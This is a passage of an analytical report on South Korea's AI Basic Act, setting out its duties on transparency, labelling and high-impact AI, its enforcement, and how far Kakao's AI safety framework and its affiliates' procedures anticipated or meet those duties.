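The statute names loan assessments, but whether its duties would reach KakaoBank if the bank used AI to score or reject loan applicants may depend on the word "provide". At a seminar in November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out that a lender with its own in-house AI could argue that it provides loans to customers and provides AI to nobody. The lender would then be neither a developer nor a service company under the Act, and it might not have to tell applicants that an AI had assessed them. Kang raised the argument as a reason to clarify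 the law, without endorsing it, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

This would be a strange result. Banks are the main users of loan-screening AI, so the exemption would remove much of what the statute put on the list, and a bank could avoid the duties by building a system itself instead of buying one. Applicants who don't know about the AI also have little chance of challenging its decision. Still, the argument follows from the text, and only clearer wording or a ruling can exclude it.

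KakaoBank may also be able to meet its AI Basic Act duties by complying with financial law. According to the law firm Daeryun, companies that fully comply with the corresponding duties in laws such as the Credit Information Act count as having complied with the AI Basic Act.

#### Health services at Kakao Healthcare

Both health care and medical devices are on the list, so whether a health service is high-impact depends on the second step. An app that charts a user's blood sugar probably has too little influence to qualify. If the same app told a diabetic how much insulin to take, a malfunction could kill the user, and it would be hard to argue that the AI was not high-impact. Kakao Healthcare would have to make that judgement for each function before launch. If a product counts as a digital medical device, complying with the Digital Medical Products Act can satisfy the corresponding duties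 under the AI Basic Act, as with credit law.

#### Hiring and taxi dispatch

The test depends on how AI is used, not on the company's industry, so any Kakao company, including Kakao itself, could have high-impact duties if it uses AI to rank job applicants. The Act also covers the main operation of transport systems, but it is unclear whether that includes matching drivers with passengers, as the group's taxi app does. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would extend the high-impact category to AI that significantly influences how work is allocated to employees and other workers, which could well include taxi dispatch.

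### Fines, investigations and the grace period

MSIT can investigate suspected breaches of the transparency, safety and high-impact duties. Its officials may inspect a company's premises and demand records, and the ministry can order a company to stop a practice and correct it. It may skip an investigation if it already has enough evidence, or if someone complained for personal gain.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 21,000 US dollars), which equals about two minutes of Kakao's 2024 revenue. MSIT can impose it directly on a company that fails to give the required notice. For breaches of the high-impact duties, it can fine a company only for ignoring a corrective order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). An order to change or suspend a feature used by tens of millions of people would be much more serious for Kakao than the fine.

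The duties have applied since January 2026, but MSIT has announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines. It will not ordinarily use either power until 22 January 2027 at the earliest, so a first fine against Kakao or anyone else is unlikely before 2027.

The ministry has spent the first year mostly giving advice. It issued five guidelines with the Decree, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. In September 2026, the Seoul Shinmun reported that the government was revising the guideline on high-impact AI to make the criteria more specific. By late that month, MSIT's help desk had received 461 online questions, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact.

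Parliament may change the duties before MSIT enforces them. Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and all were still pending in early August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Besides the bills from Ahn and Jeon, one bill would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling. Another would require operators to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. A bill from Kim Sung-won would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety.

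### Criticism from industry and civil society

Companies soon complained that the Act was vague. Five days after the vote, the Korea Internet Corporations Association called it a promotion law that blocks industry in a published paper (The Asia Business Daily, *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*). ITIF, an American think tank, criticised the Act's broad definition of an AI system and its "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, objected that the overlapping labelling rules could make a company mark the same content twice without giving users any more information.

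The loan case and the help desk's figures suggest that the complaint about vagueness is fair. The complaint about cost is stronger for a small firm that must decide by itself whether its product has a "significant impact" than for a company like Kakao, which has a legal department and already reviews its services before launch.

In December 2025, BSA (2025) asked MSIT to suspend the duties altogether. The ministry refused two days later but promised flexible enforcement, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). In March 2026, MSIT set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to look for improvements. BSA is a member and expects the group to consider whether a compute threshold is still the right test.

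Civil society groups think the Act does too little. APC, an international digital rights network, noted that it bans no uses of AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that critics of the draft Decree wanted MSIT to use its power to add fields, such as surveillance AI, to the high-impact list. MSIT added none. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* described this as a deliberate choice to keep regulation to the legal minimum, and pointed out that the compute threshold is ten times the European one.

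Kakao's models would also fall below the lower European threshold. Even with the generous 15 trillion tokens assumed above, Kanana Flag would reach less than a third of it. The narrow list of fields and the small fines matter more to Kakao's users than the threshold does. For example, an assistant that encourages emotional dependence fits none of the listed fields.

MSIT has answered calls for stricter rules by stating its priorities. When it presented the draft Decree in September 2025, it put promoting AI ahead of regulating it, and a year later the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued that the country needed responsible development more than a slower pace. These priorities leave open what a person can do after an AI system has caused harm. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at parliament's research service, said at the November seminar that the Act does not adequately address compensation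 or how developers and service companies should share responsibility. Jeong still wanted lawmakers to study the likely effects of any new rule before adopting it.

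## How far the framework anticipated the legal duties

Kakao ASI came before the AI Basic Act, but it anticipated only some of the Act's duties, and mostly not those that bind Kakao itself. The claim that the framework anticipated the law combines four premises:

- Kakao adopted the framework before the duties existed.
- Its procedures match what the duties require.
- It covers the same AI systems.
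- A company that followed it would satisfy MSIT.

### Timing and the bills before parliament

Kakao announced the framework 64 days before parliament passed the Act and 15 months before the duties took effect, but a general AI law was no longer a new idea. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) describes a series of bills from 2021 onwards that would have strengthened AI governance and protected users from harm. Many of the roughly twenty later bills that parliament merged into the Act were presumably public when Kakao launched its framework, and Kakao had staff on several MSIT committees. Asia Economy reported that Kakao included "harmonization with external regulations" when it described the framework's governance at the launch, so the company evidently expected outside rules of some kind.

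Even if Kakao expected a law, it may not have drafted the framework to fit one. If it had worked from the bills, the framework would probably include some of the Act's more distinctive features, such as labels on AI output, a test for sensitive fields like lending, or reports to a ministry. Kakao's accounts of the 2024 framework mention none of these. This isn't conclusive, since the bills differed and some of the features may have been added to the legislation late.

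The features that the framework and the Act share are fairly generic, and common international models could explain them. South Korea chaired the expert group that drafted the OECD's 2019 AI principles and helped to develop UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Its own 2020 ethical standards largely followed guidance from elsewhere, according to Park and colleagues, and left companies to regulate themselves. A government strategy of May 2021 proposed a checklist for developers to test their compliance. In January 2023, the US standards agency NIST published a risk framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Kakao's governance, identification, assessment and response correspond to these almost one to one.

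Kakao's own history supports the same conclusion. In December 2023, Kakao manager Ha Jin-hwa described a procedure of identifying risks, setting priorities and fixing problems, and linked it to the company's human rights policy, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Shares AI Ethics Policy at International Event*. Kakao had been talking to the UN human rights office every two months since 2022. It used a UN convention and a UNICEF assessment method for its later checklist on protecting children, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'* (2025). Kakao also had a domestic model, since NAVER had published its safety framework four months before Kakao did.

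Common models are therefore the better explanation for the risk cycle and the principles. Kakao adopted these practices early, but the drafters of the Act could also find them abroad.

### Duty by duty

The table compares the Act with Kakao's procedures at the end of 2024, including the group's core checklist. "No such step" means the procedure Kakao describes does not include the task. "None published" means Kakao may well do the task but has not explained how.

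| Duty (article) | Kakao's procedure in 2024 | Match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle risk management (32, 34) | Repeated cycle from design to updates | Close | Rating criteria: none published |
| Incident response (32) | Monitoring, and a principle on responding to malfunctions | Partial | Steps and deadlines: none published |
| Reporting to MSIT (32) | Results go to the ERM Committee and management | None | No such step |
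| Advance check for high-impact AI (33) | Review and risk rating before release | Weak | Check against the listed fields: none published |
| User notice (31) | Principle of telling users what the AI is for | Partial | Rules on timing and wording: none published |
| Labels on output (31) | Nothing in the framework | None | No such step |
| Explanation of results (34) | Same principle as for user notice | Weak | Method for individual results: none published |
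| Human oversight (34) | Executives approve the release | Weak | Supervision of a running system: none published |
| Documentation (34) | Signed checklists on file | Fairly close | Retention period: none published |
| Impact assessment (35) | Principle of respecting human rights | Weak | Assessment of a named service: none published |

The 2024 framework matches the law most closely on lifecycle risk management, which matters least to Kakao's legal position because Article 32 does not cover the Kanana models and Article 34 applies mostly to affiliates. The duties that certainly apply to Kakao are notice, labelling and the advance check. The framework had a broad principle relevant to notice and nothing on labelling. It included a review, but for a different purpose from the advance check.

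The Act's advance check and Kakao's own rating both come before release and can both end in the word "high", but they use different criteria. Kakao rates how risky a system still is after testing and repairs, while the Act starts from the field in which people will use the system and how much it affects them. A loan-screening model that performs flawlessly in tests could therefore get a low rating from Kakao and still be high-impact in law, while a chatbot that keeps producing abuse could get a high rating and fall outside the legal category.

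Kakao may have an incident procedure that it has not published. A company that runs a messenger for nearly the whole country must have some way of dealing with failures. However, the ERM Committee meets monthly, which would be too slow if Kakao had to meet the 24-hour deadline in MSIT's draft notice.

Kakao was also considering labels before it had a rule on them. In 2024 it devoted an issue of its monthly ethics magazine to its image generator Karlo, covering topics that included deepfakes and watermarks. Kakao also reported adding human rights criteria to the core checklist, which brings the checklist closer to an impact assessment. But it reported this eleven months after parliament passed the Act, so the addition is better evidence that Kakao adapted to the Act than that it anticipated it.

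### KakaoBank and the other affiliates

Kakao ASI applies to Kakao itself. The core checklist also covers some of the group's affiliates, but in 2024 it left out most of them, many of which may use little AI. The more serious problem for the third premise is that lending and health care, two of the group's most likely sources of high-impact duties, belong to companies with their own systems.

KakaoBank's system is the most developed of these. Kakao's technology ethics report describes it in some detail:

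1. The team that wants to introduce an AI model for a service enters it in a central register.
2. A governance team decides whether the bank's AI rules apply to the model.
3. The same governance team rates the model as high, medium or low risk, using a form and interviews.
4. For medium and high risk, the developers complete a checklist for each stage of the model's life. The governance team reviews it and can demand changes. For low risk, the checklist is voluntary.
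5. A high-risk model also needs approval from the chief AI governance officer.
6. After launch, the bank measures the model's performance at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly.

KakaoBank's internal IT audit team serves as its governance team, which gives it more distance from the developers than Kakao's safety team had in 2024. The bank is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification involves an outside auditor, who assesses the management system rather than individual loan decisions.

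The bank's researchers also worked on explanations by speeding up KernelSHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's result, so that the bank could use it in live services. The bank's examples are loan fraud, voice phishing and unusual small payments. The bank does not mention explaining to rejected applicants why they were refused, which is the case where Article 34 would matter most to a customer. The report also does not identify which of the bank's models count as high risk.

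KakaoPay, the group's payment company, is a less clear case. It applies algorithm checks to eight loan-comparison services, covering products from credit loans to car finance. An alarm goes off when someone changes a file containing an algorithm, and staff then check the reason for the change. This protects against unauthorised changes but doesn't establish whether the original ranking was fair. Because a comparison service doesn't make the lending decision, it may not be a "loan assessment" under the Act, although that distinction may matter little to a borrower who sees only the top three offers.

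Kakao Healthcare has in-house medical staff check its diabetes chatbot's answers and asks patient groups and doctors at partner hospitals for feedback. This is useful quality control, but whether it counts as the human supervision Article 34 requires depends on what those reviewers can do once the service is running.

So the third premise fails for much of the group's high-impact AI. KakaoBank has a better claim than Kakao to have anticipated those duties, and its policy is older.

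### An assistant launch, step by step

Kakao plans to launch an assistant called "AI for All" by the end of 2026, with a target of five million monthly users. It will run on KakaoTalk and handle searches, look-ups and bookings, according to 변 (2026), in *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표*. 유 (2026), in *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'*, explains that Kakao's existing assistant already reads the context of a chat and offers information before the user asks. Suppose the new assistant does the same and Kakao builds it on a Kanana model.

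Inside Kakao, the launch would go roughly like this:

1. The service team asks AI Safety for a review and makes the changes it recommends.
2. AI Safety tests the system and rates it. If the rating is high, the developers fix the system and AI Safety tests it again.
3. The AI lead completes the core checklist, the legal department reviews it, and the chief executive signs it.
4. The ERM Committee and senior management approve the release.
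5. Kakao launches the assistant and monitors it.

The legal list is different:

1. **Identify the operators (new).** Someone who merely uses AI output in their own content is not an operator, as Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) explains. Kakao is preparing the assistant with a consortium, so the partners need to settle who is responsible for what.
2. **Check each function for high impact (new).** Booking a restaurant is harmless enough. If the assistant began to assess borrowers or recommend treatment, Kakao would need a reasoned answer on file.
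3. **Tell users in advance (partly new).** The legal duty lacks the reservation about competitiveness in Kakao's transparency principle. An assistant that speaks first also makes it harder to argue that the use of AI is obvious.
4. **Label the output (new).** Kakao must choose between a visible mark and an invisible one with a separate notice.
5. **Check the training compute (new, but quick).** A Kanana model of the known sizes is far below the threshold.

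For a general assistant on a model of this size, the Act does not require safety tests, red-teaming, a risk rating or the chief executive's approval. Kakao's own process is therefore stricter than the law on safety, but less strict on what users must be told.

Even if Kakao completes both, a gap remains because KakaoTalk also carries images that people make with other companies' tools. Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out in November 2026 that the labelling duty binds AI operators but not the platforms where the output spreads, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026). Kakao therefore need not label a deepfake that a user forwards from elsewhere, although it must label a video from its own assistant.

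Kakao may not run its full internal process every time, either. Kim Kyung-hoon, Kakao's head of AI safety, acknowledged in October 2026 that it is hard to put every service through it, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다* (2026). Kakao gives teams written guidelines in advance to reduce the risk. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but the advance check in Article 33 has no exception for a busy review team, so someone still needs to ask the legal questions about a small feature that skips the full review.

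### What Kakao changed in 2025 and 2026

Kakao had begun explaining some AI features to users before the Act took effect. When it added AI summaries of unread messages to KakaoTalk in October 2025, it listed the criteria for a summary in small pop-up notes. A chat qualified if it had at least five unread messages from the past 24 hours, according to Financial News' *AI Now Summarizes Even Unread Messages* (2025).

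In December 2025, Kakao revised its terms of service, partly because of the Act. The new terms state that services may run on AI and that Kakao will notify users of AI-generated results and label them as the law requires. They took effect on 4 February 2026 and caused an uproar over a separate clause that let Kakao analyse usage patterns for recommendations and advertising. Rumours spread that anyone who failed to object within seven days would lose control of their personal data. According to Financial News' *If I didn't turn this 'thing' off, will all my personal data* (2026), Kakao denied this and dropped the clause, but kept the AI wording.

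A general notice may be enough legally. According to iNews24, Jung Ho-sun, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, told game companies in August 2026 that a general notice on a loading screen or in the terms, along with internal records of AI use, would give them a sufficient defence. But the advice concerned games in which AI made some of the backgrounds and characters, and it applies less clearly to an assistant that joins a private conversation.

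Kakao also issued an internal guideline on AI transparency to coincide with the Act, emphasising advance notice and labelling. In September 2026, eight months after the labelling duty took effect, it began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to a feature that turns photos from KakaoTalk chats into AI videos. ZDNet Korea mentions only this feature. The delay suggests that Kakao did not have the technology ready when the law began, but it doesn't show a breach, because Kakao may have used visible labels in the meantime.

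Some training also came more than four months after the duties began to apply. On 8 June 2026, compliance officers from Kakao, KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Mobility and Kakao Entertainment attended a workshop where a Kim & Chang lawyer explained the Act and how companies should respond. The officers asked about cases that could arise in their own businesses, according to Digital Today (2026). The workshop may not have been their first briefing.

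Kakao presented version 2.0 of the framework in October 2026. It keeps the principles and the risk cycle but replaces the old classification with three types, five risks and twelve detailed risks, each with its own test scenarios. The main reason for the change is the rise of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Kim said that checking a chatbot's output is enough, but an agent must be checked at every step to see whether it has gone beyond what the user delegated. These checks would bring the framework much closer to real human oversight. They were still only planned in October, though Kakao promised to build such controls as soon as possible.

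### Whether following it would satisfy the ministry

Following the 2024 framework exactly would not have been enough to comply with the law in 2026. A team could have tested an image generator, obtained a low rating, collected every signature and launched it without a label, in breach of Article 31. The fourth premise is therefore false for the original framework. The transparency guideline and the new terms make Kakao's compliance look much more likely, but the ministry does not appear to have published any finding on it. The lack of a finding during the grace period is not evidence for or against compliance.

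A sceptic could argue that a framework without outside checks proves very little, whatever it contains. Outsiders could not tell a strict procedure from a lenient one, because Kakao does not publish the results.

Compliance depends on people and records, and Kakao had started to build up both before it had to. By the time the Act took effect, it had a nearly two-year-old safety team, lawyers with a fixed place in the approval process, and an archive of signed checklists. People previously scored the answers in its tests by hand, but it has since built an evaluation platform that stores test logs. A company with these resources can add a question about high-impact AI to an existing form, while one without them first has to find out which of its products use AI.

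The reply seems right about Kakao's capacity, and the objection seems right about the results. The transparency guideline is some evidence of that capacity, since Kakao could distribute it through existing channels. The late watermark shows that the company was not always ready despite having that capacity.

Outside checks have also grown a little. Korea AISI now evaluates some of Kakao's AI services and technology jointly with the company. The Kakao group's Compliance and Trust Committee, which Digital Today describes as independent, has evaluated the compliance systems of major affiliates since 2025 and found an improvement in its second round. But it looks at matters such as the board's involvement in compliance and does not test AI models.

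The filed checklists would be the best evidence either way. If MSIT asks for the records of a particular launch after the grace period, Kakao will have to produce a checklist that shows who decided the service was not high-impact, why, and how users would learn they were dealing with AI.
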